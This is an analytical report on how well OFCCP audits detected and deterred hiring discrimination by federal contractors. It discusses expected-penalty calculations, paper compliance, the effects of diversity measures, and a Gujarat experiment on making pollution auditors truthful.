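OFCCP checked the quality of its audits by re-examining a tenth of its closed cases. It reported that the rate of errors serious enough to affect whether an officer could identify discrimination had fallen from 26% in fiscal 2012 to 2%. But the share of reviews that found discrimination also fell, from 3% in 2012 to 1% in 2015. If audits had become that much better at detecting discrimination, we would expect this share to rise, unless discrimination was falling quickly. The rechecks may have tested only whether officers followed procedure, in which case they would have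 missed any problem that wasn't visible in the contractor's documents.

### Separating prevalence from detection

To tell the two worlds apart, an agency needs to audit a random sample of firms and then check some of the passing firms more thoroughly. Suppose it draws 1,000 contractors at random and gives each an ordinary audit. In both worlds, 30 fail and 970 pass. It then picks 200 of the 970 at random and investigates them by visiting the workplace, interviewing rejected applicants and comparing the original applications with the figures the firm submitted.

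If ordinary audits catch every violator, the deeper check will find none among the firms that passed. If they catch one in ten, 270 of the 970 firms that passed are violators, and the agency should find about 56 of them among the 200 it rechecks. Even a fairly small sample would clearly distinguish these cases. The deeper check will also miss some violations, so it gives a minimum for how common they are and a maximum for the share that ordinary audits detect.

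Abt's study included the random sample but, as far as OFCCP's account shows, not the deeper check. So its 3.3% figure is a better guide than most to what ordinary audits would find across the contractors it covered, but we can infer little from it about how many of them were discriminating. Abt drew the sample from only 26,451 of about 96,000 contractor establishments, after excluding firms that had recently been reviewed or surveyed, among others.

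Most random audits go to firms with nothing to find. An agency that can do 2,000 audits a year and has a screen as good as Abt's would find about 132 discriminators by auditing only flagged firms, against 66 by auditing at random. If it used 200 of those audits for a random sample and the rest for flagged firms, it would still find about 125. The random sample would let it estimate how often ordinary audits find discrimination among all contractors, to within about 2.5 percentage points after one year and 1.1 points after five. It would also supply cases from outside the flagged group, which OFCCP's failed risk model lacked.

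The finding rate among flagged firms can't show how common violations are, because it rises whenever the screen improves, even if contractors are behaving better. The Fourth Amendment did not prevent OFCCP from selecting firms at random, since a random draw is a neutral criterion. OFCCP covered more workers with each audit by choosing the largest establishments first, but it neither targeted likely violators nor learned how common violations were.

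## Did the threat of an audit deter firms that were not audited?

Nobody has measured whether the threat of an OFCCP audit changed hiring at contractors that the agency never audited, an effect called general deterrence. There is some evidence, mostly from the thorough reviews of the 1970s, that audits affected the firms that went through them, which is called specific deterrence. A rough calculation suggests that the financial threat was tiny for most contractors and serious only for those that depended on federal work.

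### What a violator could expect to pay

In the standard economic model, a firm compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the average penalty it can expect:

expected penalty = chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the violation × cost of being found out

A settlement described in the Department of Labor's *Penn State to pay $703K, enter into conciliation agreement*, a page of press releases from 2024, gives a realistic figure for what a finding of discrimination could cost a firm. In a routine review of a North Carolina factory run by Leggett & Platt, which makes bedding components and furniture, OFCCP concluded that the company had discriminated against 308 applicants for production jobs over two years. The company agreed to pay $407,402 in back wages and interest, about $1,300 per applicant, and to offer 30 of them jobs as positions opened.

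OFCCP audited about 2% of contractors a year. Nobody knows what share of violations its audits detected, so the 30% used here is an assumption. The expected penalty is then 0.02 × 0.30 × $407,402, or about $2,400 a year. Even if every audit caught every violation, it would be only about $8,100 a year.

If fixing a discriminatory hiring process would cost a firm $20,000 a year, the settlement would have to be $3.3 million for the expected penalty to match that cost. A firm that left the problem alone for ten years would have about a 6% chance of being caught.

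The penalty could also come late. OFCCP scheduled a review of the car rental company Enterprise in the Baltimore area in May 2008, and an administrative law judge issued a recommended decision in July 2019, according to LexBlog's *Three Things Affirmative Action Employers Can Learn from OFCCP v. Enterprise* (2019). At a 5% discount rate, a penalty 11 years away counts for 58% of its face value.

The calculation leaves out legal fees and bad publicity. Leonard (1984), in *What Promises Are Worth*, suggests that firms under review may also have feared Title VII lawsuits, which could cost far more than anything OFCCP imposed. The staff time spent answering an audit gives firms no reason to stop discriminating, because innocent firms have to spend it too.

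The chance of an audit also varied widely. In 1976, when the contracting agencies still did the reviews, the Defense Department reviewed 24% of its identified contractors, compared with an average of 11% across all agencies. At a 24% audit rate, a settlement the size of Leggett & Platt's would imply an expected penalty of about $29,000 a year. But settlements were smaller then. Leonard reports that back pay awarded in 1973 and 1974 averaged $63 per person.

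### How much did debarment add?

A firm that lost its federal contracts could lose much more than back pay. If *q* is the chance that a detected violation ends in debarment, the cost of being found out becomes:

settlement + *q* × loss from debarment

The table uses the same settlement and chances of audit and detection, with an assumed *q* of 1%. The first two firms are debarred for a year and lose the 10% profit they would have made on federal sales. The third sells only to the federal government, so debarment puts it out of business.

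| Firm | Loss if debarred | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 a year in federal sales | $50,000 | About $2,450 |
| $80 million a year in federal sales | $8 million | About $2,900 |
| Worth $500 million, all sales federal | $500 million | About $32,400 |

The sales figures in the first two rows are roughly those of Leggett & Platt and the machinery maker Caterpillar. Since 2018, Leggett & Platt had held just over $3 million in federal contracts and Caterpillar more than $481 million. Caterpillar settled a hiring case in 2024 for $800,000. The risk of debarment barely changes the expected penalty for firms like these, but it multiplies the penalty by 13 for the firm that depends wholly on federal contracts.

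The contractor at the Savannah River nuclear site did all its business with the federal government and employed 6,000 people, according to FedSmith's *50th Anniversary Celebration of a Little Known Federal Anti Discrimination Agency* (2015). It could have appealed against a finding of pay discrimination, but losing might have led to debarment and bankruptcy. It instead signed a conciliation agreement while denying liability.

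One percent is probably a high estimate of the share of discrimination findings that led to debarment. In a column in Mitratech's *The Fox OFCCP Report*, John Fox, a lawyer who represents contractors and used to work at OFCCP, counts about 65 debarments between 1965 and 2013, after hundreds of thousands of audits. If there were 200,000 audits and 3% of them found discrimination, 65 debarments would be about 1% of the findings. But Fox says almost all of OFCCP's court cases concerned access to data, not discrimination, so the share debarred for discrimination was probably lower.

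Fox also argues in Circa's *The Myth of OFCCP's Debarment Authority* (2013) that debarment was never really a punishment, because the executive order let the government withhold contracts only until the contractor satisfied the Secretary of Labor that it would comply. He compares this to civil contempt of court, where a person can leave jail by obeying the judge. One of his clients, a security company with a single $150,000 federal contract, received notice of 41 audits and refused the last 19. OFCCP sued over two of those refusals. The company gave in a week before trial, almost two years into the dispute, and the judge dismissed the case without penalty.

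If Fox is right, a rational firm could resist until it lost and then comply, so the loss from debarment in the formula would be close to zero. The judge in the Enterprise case recommended debarment but suspended it on condition that the company cooperated, which fits Fox's account. The regulation gave the agency somewhat more power than Fox allows, though. Its text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, permitted debarment for any violation, either indefinitely or for a fixed minimum period of at least six months. A firm debarred for a fixed period could therefore remain barred after it had corrected the violation.

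But deterrence depends on what managers believe, and Fox concedes that many contractors wrongly feared being debarred for resisting. OFCCP's director at the time called debarment a "powerful tool" that the agency rarely used. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017), a business lobby, complained that this power emboldened the agency and made contractors reluctant to challenge it. These accounts suggest that the threat helped OFCCP get documents and settlements from firms it was already auditing, but they don't show that other firms changed how they hired.

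Leonard has some evidence on whether the prospect of losing a contract changed hiring. In the 1970s, officials reviewed some firms just before awarding them a large contract, when the firms had reason to please the government. Such reviews made up 29% of his sample. Only Black women's share of employment grew significantly faster after these reviews than after ordinary ones. But few firms lost a contract this way, and the courts disliked the practice, so managers may not have taken the threat seriously.

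### Why the threat is hard to isolate

Every contractor that had to write an affirmative action plan also faced a possible audit, so the contractor effect combines the effects of the audit threat and the order's requirements. To isolate the effect of the threat, a researcher would need to compare contractors with the same duties but different chances of being audited.

The programme produced such differences. The Defense Department's contractors faced twice the average risk of an audit in 1976, and OFCCP's district offices later had very different numbers of staff. But Defense contractors also differed from other contractors in what they made and where, and a firm could respond to its local risk only if it knew what that risk was. Firms could more easily have known that large workplaces were more likely to be audited, but size affects hiring in many other ways.

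Even an ideal experiment on audits would miss general deterrence. In the randomised study that Arnold Ventures funded, the establishments OFCCP chose and those it passed over had all faced the threat of an audit beforehand. If that threat had already raised the minority share by 1 percentage point everywhere and an audit added 0.2 points, the experiment would show an effect of 0.2 points. If a company applied what it learned from an audit at its other sites, the measured effect would be smaller still.

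The contractor effect gives a rough upper limit on the effect of the threat. In Leonard's study of 1974 to 1980, Black men's employment grew 3.8% more over six years at unreviewed contractors than at other firms. The threat can't have added more than that, unless something else about being a contractor was holding Black men's employment down. In Census data for 2000 to 2014, Amano-Patiño and colleagues found no measurable gain when a workplace became a contractor, which suggests the threat did little to change the make-up of workforces in that period.

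These limits apply only to headcounts, which can miss a firm that stopped discriminating but had few vacancies.

### Is a likely penalty or a heavy one the better deterrent?

In the formula, doubling the chance of an audit has the same effect as doubling the penalty. *Choices That Increase Compliance* (Edwards, 1991) surveyed corporate officials about equal employment rules to test whether managers respond that way. Both the chance of detection and the likely sanction influenced their compliance decisions, as the formula predicts. But investigations that stressed heavy sanctions seemed to encourage compliance more than those that stressed the certainty of detection, and Edwards expected an agency that investigated only small complaints to have less success.

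One possible reason is that managers dislike risking large losses. A 0.6% chance of losing $400,000 and a 0.06% chance of losing $4 million have the same expected cost, but the larger loss might end a manager's career. But a manager who treats any chance below 1% as zero would ignore both. Edwards found support for a version of the model that allows for "bounded rationality", in which people use limited information and simple rules instead of working out every probability.

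If the result holds, OFCCP moved in the wrong direction in the 1980s, when it did more reviews and imposed fewer sanctions. But the result comes from a survey, and officials may not know what drives their company's hiring. They may also find it more respectable to say they respond to serious penalties than to admit they expect not to be caught.

### Did penalised firms offend again?

The Labor Department commissioned a study of how often contractors that had broken the rules broke them again, and whether remedies and press releases discouraged repeat violations. The study, *Using Administrative Data to Address Federal Contractor Violations of Equal Employment Opportunity* (Maxwell, Moorthy and colleagues, 2013), examined reviews that OFCCP closed between fiscal years 2003 and 2012. The public data file contains 46,198 reviews.

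This was a direct attempt to measure specific deterrence, but poor records undermined it. According to the Department of Labor's summary, OFCCP needed better records of violations and remedies and a better way to identify the same contractor across reviews. The identification problem is especially damaging because a repeat offender listed under two identifiers looks like two first-time offenders, which makes remedies seem to work better than they do.

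According to the Department of Labor's guide to the data file, the researchers coded violations and remedies from both the agreements and OFCCP's database, flagged agreements whose remedies were missing, and estimated the size and location of some parent companies.

Better records would have solved only part of the problem. At a 2% yearly chance of review, a firm reviewed at the start of the period had about a 17% chance of another review in the next nine years, so most repeat violations would have gone undetected. OFCCP also presumably reserved its strongest remedies for the worst violators. If those firms reoffended more often, the remedies could look harmful even if they helped.

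The same doubt applies to Leonard's results for conciliation agreements in the 1970s. At the 122 establishments that had signed one, white men's employment grew significantly faster than elsewhere, and no other group's growth rate differed significantly.

### What lawsuits suggest about firms that escaped

Lawsuits are the closest substitute for audits in the evidence on general deterrence, because some researchers have studied firms that weren't sued. Kalev and Dobbin describe a study by Leonard, who used EEO-1 reports from 1966 and 1978 and found that Black employment improved more in industries and states where companies faced more Title VII class actions. The difference was especially large for Black women and in professional and managerial jobs. These gains could include changes at firms that acted to avoid being sued, but Leonard didn't separate those firms from the ones that were sued.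 Places with many lawsuits may also have had stronger civil rights groups, which could have pressed employers in other ways.

Skaggs did look at competitors separately, in a study of supermarkets from 1983 to 1998 that Kalev and Dobbin also describe. After one supermarket was sued for discrimination, its competitors moved more women into management, but not more African Americans. Once the case ended in a settlement or an award, the proportions of women and African Americans among their managers fell. Fear of a lawsuit may have produced a temporary response, or even some resentment.

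*Under the Radar* (Knight, Dobbin and Kalev, 2022) tracked the workforces of 632 firms from 1987 to 2012. All of the firms settled or lost discrimination cases brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII. The cases began between 1997 and 2006. The researchers divided the firms into four groups by size.

| Employees when the case began | Change in management afterwards |
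|---|---|
| 65 to 706 | White men gained; Hispanic women, Black men and Asian American women lost ground |
| 712 to 3,459 | No significant change for women or minority groups |
| 3,583 to 17,711 | No significant change for women or minority groups |
| 18,439 or more | All minority groups gained; white women did not |

Even in the largest firms, most of the gains were at headquarters. Black women's share of managers there rose from 1.8% to 3.1%, but at other sites it rose only from 3.0% to 3.2%. Knight and colleagues think managers tend to resent being told how to run their business, and that large firms overcome this resistance because investors, journalists and campaigners are watching them. Small firms attract less attention and can ignore the message or retaliate.

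Headquarters changed by similar amounts whether or not the settlement required money or new policies, which led the researchers to conclude that visibility matters more than punishment. That seems to conflict with Edwards's finding about severity. But only 48 of the 172 cases in the largest group had no recorded payment or policy change, and for some of these the court records may have been incomplete. Every firm in the study had also been through a federal lawsuit, which is costly whatever the settlement terms.

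Another weakness of the headquarters result is that the model adjusts for trends common to all workplaces of similar-sized firms, but not for trends specific to headquarters. If large companies were diversifying their head offices faster than their branches regardless of lawsuits, the estimated effect of lawsuits would include some of that change. The smallest firms' headquarters showed no similar gains, but that doesn't rule this out, because large companies were more likely to have diversity programmes.

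Knight and colleagues studied only firms that had been sued, so their results concern specific deterrence. The results still make it harder to believe that audits strongly deterred smaller contractors that were not audited. About 90% of the contractors in the 2003 to 2012 review data had between 50 and 999 workers, although some of these were probably branches of larger companies. If firms of that size often don't improve after losing a case, an OFCCP audit of another firm seems unlikely to have changed them much, especially since an audit that ended without a settlement would rarely have made the news.

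## Where did firms comply only on paper?

Paper compliance means producing the documents a rule requires without changing the conduct it targets. It was probably common among federal contractors, but nobody has measured how common. Some contractors never wrote an affirmative action plan, and most contractors audited in 2015 submitted theirs late. Several popular equal opportunity measures did little for women and minority workers. Contractors almost never reached the goals in their plans, but the plans weren't empty, since contractors that set higher goals later employed more women and minority workers.

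### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

The best-known explanation of paper compliance comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, and it begins with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without clearly defining it, according to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from the podcast Talking About Organizations. Employers had to work out what the law required, and the answer kept changing. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose hiring test covered academic skills that the jobs didn't need. Black applicants from poor segregated schools failed the test at high rates. The text of the Act gave employers little indication that such a test was illegal.

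Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman (1992) traced how these spread using a survey of 346 organisations. *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work*, a research review by Dobbin and Kalev (2021), cites her among the scholars who found that public agencies and non-profit organisations adopted such measures early because they face more pressure to conform. Many of the measures were cheap and left managers free to hire as before. A firm could, for example, copy a sexual harassment complaint procedure from a website.

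Personnel managers spread the new measures from firm to firm, and they had a professional interest in doing so. In a study of wrongful dismissal, Edelman and colleagues found that personnel experts exaggerated both the risk of a lawsuit and how much a written statement of the employer's right to dismiss staff would protect the firm. The statements soon became widespread anyway.

In the last step of the theory, regulators and judges accept the common practice as compliance. Once most employers have a grievance procedure, a judge may treat having one as a sign of good faith and be suspicious of an employer without one. Employers have then helped set the standard courts judge them by. Edelman calls this the "endogeneity" of law.

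In 2011, Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. *Progressive Corporations at Work* (Kim, Kalev and Dobbin, 2012) quotes their main finding that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures and ultimately inferred from their presence that the employer had not discriminated. Government lawyers also favoured familiar measures. Dobbin and Kalev report that, among discrimination settlements in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission negotiated changes, 88% required a posted policy, 87% training and 32% a grievance system.

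Judges' growing deference could partly reflect which cases reached them. Employers can settle the cases they expect to lose, so judges see a larger share of cases in which the employer has a good defence. It is also not always a mistake for the law to follow what firms already do. In 1972 the Commission advised employers to offer maternity leave that protected women's jobs, because leading firms were already doing so. Courts, states and eventually Congress followed, and Dobbin and Kalev cite evidence that parental leave helped women move into management. The danger is that officials approve a common practice without checking whether it works.

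The theory also fits the contract programme less neatly than it fits the Civil Rights Act. OFCCP told contractors in detail what to put in a plan. But whether a contractor had made a good-faith effort to carry out the plan remained vague, and the contractor kept the evidence. According to Dobbin and Kalev, early officials pressed firms to adopt uncommon practices that looked promising, so a regulator doesn't have to accept whatever is popular.

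### Missing and late plans

The simplest way to break the rules was not to write a plan. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) found that 7% of contractors had never had one, using the same survey of human resources managers as Kalev and Dobbin's study of reviews. Of the firms that had never held a contract, 20% had written a plan, either to bid for work or to set their own goals.

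Many more contractors had a plan in some years but not in others. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015), a later study based on the same survey, reports in a footnote that about two thirds of employers with federal contracts lacked plans and about a quarter of those without contracts had them. The first figure conflicts with the paper's own averages, in which workplaces held contracts in 48% of the yearly records and had plans in 45%. If only a third of contractors had plans, the total with plans would be 0.48 × 1/3 + 0.52 × 1/4, or 29%. If two thirds had them, the total would be 45%, matching the paper's average. The footnote probably swaps the shares of contractors with and without plans, which would mean that about a third of contractors' yearly records show no plan.

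Some of those contractors were not breaking the rules. Their contracts may have been worth less than $50,000, or head office may have kept a plan that the local manager didn't know about. The managers were also recalling events from up to 30 years earlier.

OFCCP had no way to find the missing plans except by auditing. Bidders had to state whether they had plans on file, but officials told GAO that they couldn't verify whether a contractor had written a plan or updated it each year. Even in an audit, until December 2010, an officer who saw no sign of discrimination in the data could close the case without checking the plan for other violations.

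In 2015, close to 85% of audited establishments failed to submit a plan within 30 days of OFCCP's request, even though the rules already required them to have an up-to-date plan and OFCCP typically sent a courtesy notice before the formal letter. Some contractors probably didn't write or update their plans until they heard from the agency.

But a plan's late arrival doesn't by itself show when the contractor wrote it. OFCCP also asked for hiring and pay data in the letter, and a firm might have held back a finished plan while its lawyers checked the rest. OFCCP granted some extensions, and officials said requests for them were not unusual. Drafts and internal emails could show when the contractor wrote the plan.

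GAO suggested that contractors submit their plans electronically or certify each year that they had updated them. Submission would at least show that a plan existed. Certification would be weaker evidence, because bidders already made a similar statement that nobody could check. Neither would show whether anyone at the firm used the plan.

### Violations in the records

From fiscal year 2010 to 2015, OFCCP officers cited violations in 4,683 reviews outside construction. In 92% of these reviews, they cited only technical violations, such as failures to keep records, file reports or display notices. The other 360 reviews included a finding of discrimination.

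The number of technical violations depended heavily on what officers looked for. At the end of 2010, OFCCP began requiring a full desk audit in every review. The next table separates the two kinds of violation.

| Fiscal year | Reviews | Technical violations only | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4,445 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 2011 | 3,464 | 24% | 2.2% |
| 2012 | 3,496 | 30% | 2.5% |
| 2013 | 3,696 | 25% | 1.5% |
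| 2014 | 3,471 | 13% | 1.1% |
| 2015 | 2,345 | 15% | 1.4% |

The share of reviews with only technical violations almost doubled in two years. Contractors' record-keeping is unlikely to have worsened that much so quickly, so officers were probably finding faults they would have missed before. The later fall is harder to explain, and may partly reflect OFCCP's unreliable counts of technical violations.

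Some of these violations were probably trivial, but poor records can also hide discrimination. GAO describes a social services organisation that had no system for tracking applicants, hires, promotions and dismissals. Without a list of applicants, an officer can't compare the hiring rates of men and women, so the audit would probably end in a technical violation even if the organisation had been turning women away. OFCCP made the organisation set up a tracking system and keep the data for at least two years.

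When files were missing, a firm usually had to promise to keep better ones, while complete files could lead to back pay. A firm that discriminated might therefore have been better off losing its records than keeping them. Clean records don't prove that a firm hired fairly, but an auditor can at least test them.

### Goals that firms missed but acted on

Leonard's 1985 review described contractors' affirmative action goals as greatly inflated but "not hollow promises". His *What Promises Are Worth* compared the goals that contractors set with their later employment. Kalev and colleagues report that the study covered 3,091 contractors and that virtually none of them ever achieved their goals. But the establishments that promised to employ more women and minorities did employ more in the following years, which suggests that the plans were more than paperwork.

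Two hypothetical firms show how both findings can be true. Each starts with a workforce that is 10% minority. The first promises to reach 15% and gets to 11%, while the second promises 11% and gets to 10.2%. An auditor who checks only whether firms met their goals will record two failures, but a researcher who compares the firms will find that the one with the higher goal made more progress.

Leonard concluded that the goals had prompted the increases. A written target may well have given personnel managers something to hold other managers to. But a firm that already intended to recruit more minority workers would also have set a higher goal. The goal would then be a very optimistic forecast, and the firm might have hired the same people without it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need cases where officials pushed firms into higher goals for reasons unrelated to the firms'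 intentions.

Leonard's conclusion also applies only to establishments that officials had reviewed, so someone from the government had probably read their plans. Goals that no outsider read may have had less effect.

The results count against the claim that goals worked as strict quotas, since firms would have met quotas much more often. But they don't settle the Labor Department's objection that goals put pressure on employers to hire by race, because a firm can give some applicants an unlawful preference while trying to reach a target and still fall short of it.

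### Which measures went with change?

Kalev and colleagues compared seven measures at 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, using the same method Kalev and Dobbin used for reviews. The table shows the change in each group's odds of being in management. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | (+1%) | +4% |
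| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | (0%) | −6% | (+3%) |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | (−3%) | −8% |
| Networking groups | +8% | (+1%) | −9% |
| Mentoring | (0%) | +24% | (+4%) |

The first three measures make a particular person or group responsible for progress, and they had the most consistent results. A plan belongs with them because contractors had to name an official to carry it out, but its effects were modest. In the average workplace that adopted a plan, white women's share of management rose from 13.2% to 14.2%, and Black men's from 2.4% to 2.5%. Training was the least effective measure, although by 2002 it was the most common after the plan.

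The effect of a diversity measure could depend heavily on whether anyone was responsible for progress. When firms without a plan, committee or diversity staff began rating managers on diversity, white men's odds of being in management rose by 34%. At firms with at least one of these, the odds fell by about 3%. Mentoring raised Black women's odds of being in management by about 35% at firms where someone was responsible and had no significant effect at the others. Kalev and colleagues argue that when everyone shares responsibility for diversity but no one has it as their main job, managers with production targets will neglect it.

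A firm may also appoint a committee because it has already decided to change. If a new chief executive appoints a committee and promotes more women in the same year, the committee's estimated effect will include those promotions. The estimates for committees and full-time staff are based on few workplaces, since each appears in only about 5% of the yearly records.

Dobbin and colleagues extended the analysis to 816 workplaces and to measures such as job tests, grievance procedures and recruitment programmes. In the average workplace, recruitment programmes for women raised white women's share of management from 22.0% to 24.3%, and most minority groups gained too. But at firms with neither a federal contract nor a diversity manager, job tests for managers lowered the shares of management jobs held by white women and by Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women by 10% to 17% each.

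Tests should limit favouritism if managers use them honestly, but Dobbin and colleagues describe cases in which managers didn't. At the Swift meatpacking company in the 1950s, white managers told Black workers they had failed a test without scoring it, then promoted white workers who hadn't taken one. In a more recent case in Ohio, managers testified that they scored multiple-choice tests subjectively and that company policy was to destroy them afterwards.

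The researchers also asked whether two kinds of monitor, a federal contract and an internal diversity manager, improved the effects of five measures on eight groups. Of the 80 combinations, monitoring significantly helped women or minorities in 27 and hurt them in three. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in total. Job tests had no significant negative effects at federal contractors.

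That sounds like strong support for outside monitoring, but the benefit is smaller than it seems for some groups, because contractors without these measures started from a worse position. Take a workplace that has none of the other four measures. Compared with a non-contractor without job tests, the coefficients imply that Black men's odds of being in management were:

- 13% lower at a non-contractor with tests
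- 9% lower at a contractor without tests
- 12% lower at a contractor with tests

Black men therefore fared hardly better at contractors with tests than at non-contractors with tests. The difference was much larger for white women, for whom tests were associated with 13% lower odds at non-contractors but 6% higher odds at contractors.

The measures had no better effects at firms that had been through a compliance review or had a written plan. Dobbin and colleagues infer that managers took more care because they expected someone might check their decisions, which would be a form of general deterrence. But the researchers couldn't observe managers' thinking, and contractors differ from other firms in many ways besides the chance of an audit. Only about 15% of the yearly records came after a first review, so the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit from reviews.

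In their 2021 review, Dobbin and Kalev conclude that corporate compliance with civil rights law has largely failed. Firms adopted what was visible and easy, and officials approved it. Diversity task forces, for example, raised the share of management jobs held by each of four groups of women by at least 12%, but only about a fifth of medium and large firms had one. Mandatory diversity training was far more common, and Black women's share of management jobs fell by 10% after firms introduced it.

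This is roughly what Edelman's theory would predict, but the evidence is narrower than the conclusion suggests. Much of it comes from the researchers' own survey, so the studies don't independently confirm one another. They also measure success by who holds management jobs. A grievance procedure might get a mistreated worker a fair hearing without changing who holds those jobs, and a firm that treats every applicant equally may still end up with the same mix of managers. People who think the law requires only equal treatment wouldn't call either a failure.

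### Signs of paper compliance

A firm whose workforce hasn't changed may have ignored its own plan, followed only part of it, or followed all of it without success. Asking what the managers intended doesn't help much. Kim and colleagues point out that some managers may have adopted programmes only to impress regulators and judges, yet some of those programmes worked anyway. Other managers probably used legal compliance as a cover for changes they already wanted.

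An auditor can more easily check what the firm did. The signs below follow from the evidence on plans, goals and job tests, though no study has tested them together.

| What to check | Paper compliance | Partial compliance | Sincere but ineffective effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the firm wrote its plan | After the audit letter | On time at some sites | On time |
| The responsible official | Has a title but no time or authority | Has authority over some departments | Has time, authority and access to senior managers |
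| Hiring decisions | Same as before | Follow the plan in some departments | Follow the plan throughout |
| Results | No change | Change only where managers follow the plan | Little or no change |
| Response to a missed goal | Same goal and same excuse next year | Action on some of the gaps | A search for the cause, then a new method |

Almost every contractor in Leonard's study missed a goal, so a missed goal is not on its own a useful sign of paper compliance. Workforce figures can't separate paper compliance from a failed effort, because they look flat in both cases. The audited establishments where Amano-Patiño and colleagues reported a "disconnect" in 2025 could therefore include both kinds of firm. A well-written plan doesn't help to tell firms apart either, because any of the three kinds could produce one.

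The most useful evidence is usually the records a firm kept as it made individual decisions. If a firm says it hires by test score, an auditor can compare the marked tests with the list of people hired. If managers often passed over the top scorers, or can't produce the tests, the procedure exists only on paper and the firm needs closer supervision. If managers hired strictly by score and the test still screened out qualified women, the firm followed its procedure but needs a better test.

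Firms could learn to fake some of these signs once they knew what auditors looked for. Backdating a plan or giving someone a title is easy, but forging several years of graded tests that agree with the payroll and what rejected applicants remember would be much harder.

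## What has made audits more truthful or effective in controlled tests?

The government never assigned different kinds of audit to contractors at random, so the contract programme's records can't show whether a better-designed audit would have worked. Other regulators have come closer to testing this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors stopped filing most of their false clean reports once plants no longer chose or paid them and independent engineers re-measured part of their work. In California, workplaces given random safety inspections went on to have about 9% fewer injuries than similar workplaces.

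### Auditors who depended on the plants

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to get a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could hire someone else the next year if it disliked the report.

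*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

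1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

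Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit. The figures for the new rules follow from the paper's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 81% of the false reports of compliance.

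Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings were. Auditors seem to have produced those reports by making up figures low enough to pass without drawing attention. Under the new rules, 39% of their readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings, so auditors probably still made up some readings.

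Advance notice, a more innocent explanation for the gap, can't account for much of it. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly for the day, but they also knew this under the new rules, where the gap was small.

The new rules changed how individual firms reported, so the effect did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the two years, the share of readings that such firms reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower under the new rules than under the old ones.

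### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit was only 2.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, many of which probably polluted less but stayed above the limit. The average also depends on a few extreme readings, and the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1%.

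The dirtiest plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Around a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or water at least once in the year before the study. OFCCP, by contrast, debarred only about 65 firms in nearly fifty years. Accurate reports might change behaviour much less where the regulator rarely acts on them.

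More truthful auditing doesn't help with plants that file no audit report. Around 30% of the plants filed none in a given year, and the new rules made no significant difference to this. The researchers suspect that the plants that didn't file under the old rules included especially dirty ones.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each change alone, and they expected some to be useless without the others. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

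The higher fee is unlikely to explain the result by itself. The researchers set it to cover the cost of measuring and leave a modest profit. But they estimate that an auditor who switched from inventing readings under the old rules to taking real ones under the new rules received about 21,000 rupees more per audit and spent about 26,000 more. On average, the switch therefore reduced the auditor's profit by about 5,000 rupees per audit.

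Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the new rules, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year and had just shown them how their earlier readings scored, and either could have contributed to the jump.

An Italian reform gives better evidence on who chooses the auditor. In 2011, Italy began assigning auditors to municipalities at random, where mayors had previously picked them. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that municipalities under the new system ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more in taxes. The improvement was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of being too close to the people they checked. It was also greater where auditors had more expertise,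 so random assignment may lose some of its benefit if it replaces an expert with a less skilled auditor. The government phased in the reform rather than running an experiment, and better municipal finances are only indirect evidence that auditors became more truthful.

### Random safety inspections in California

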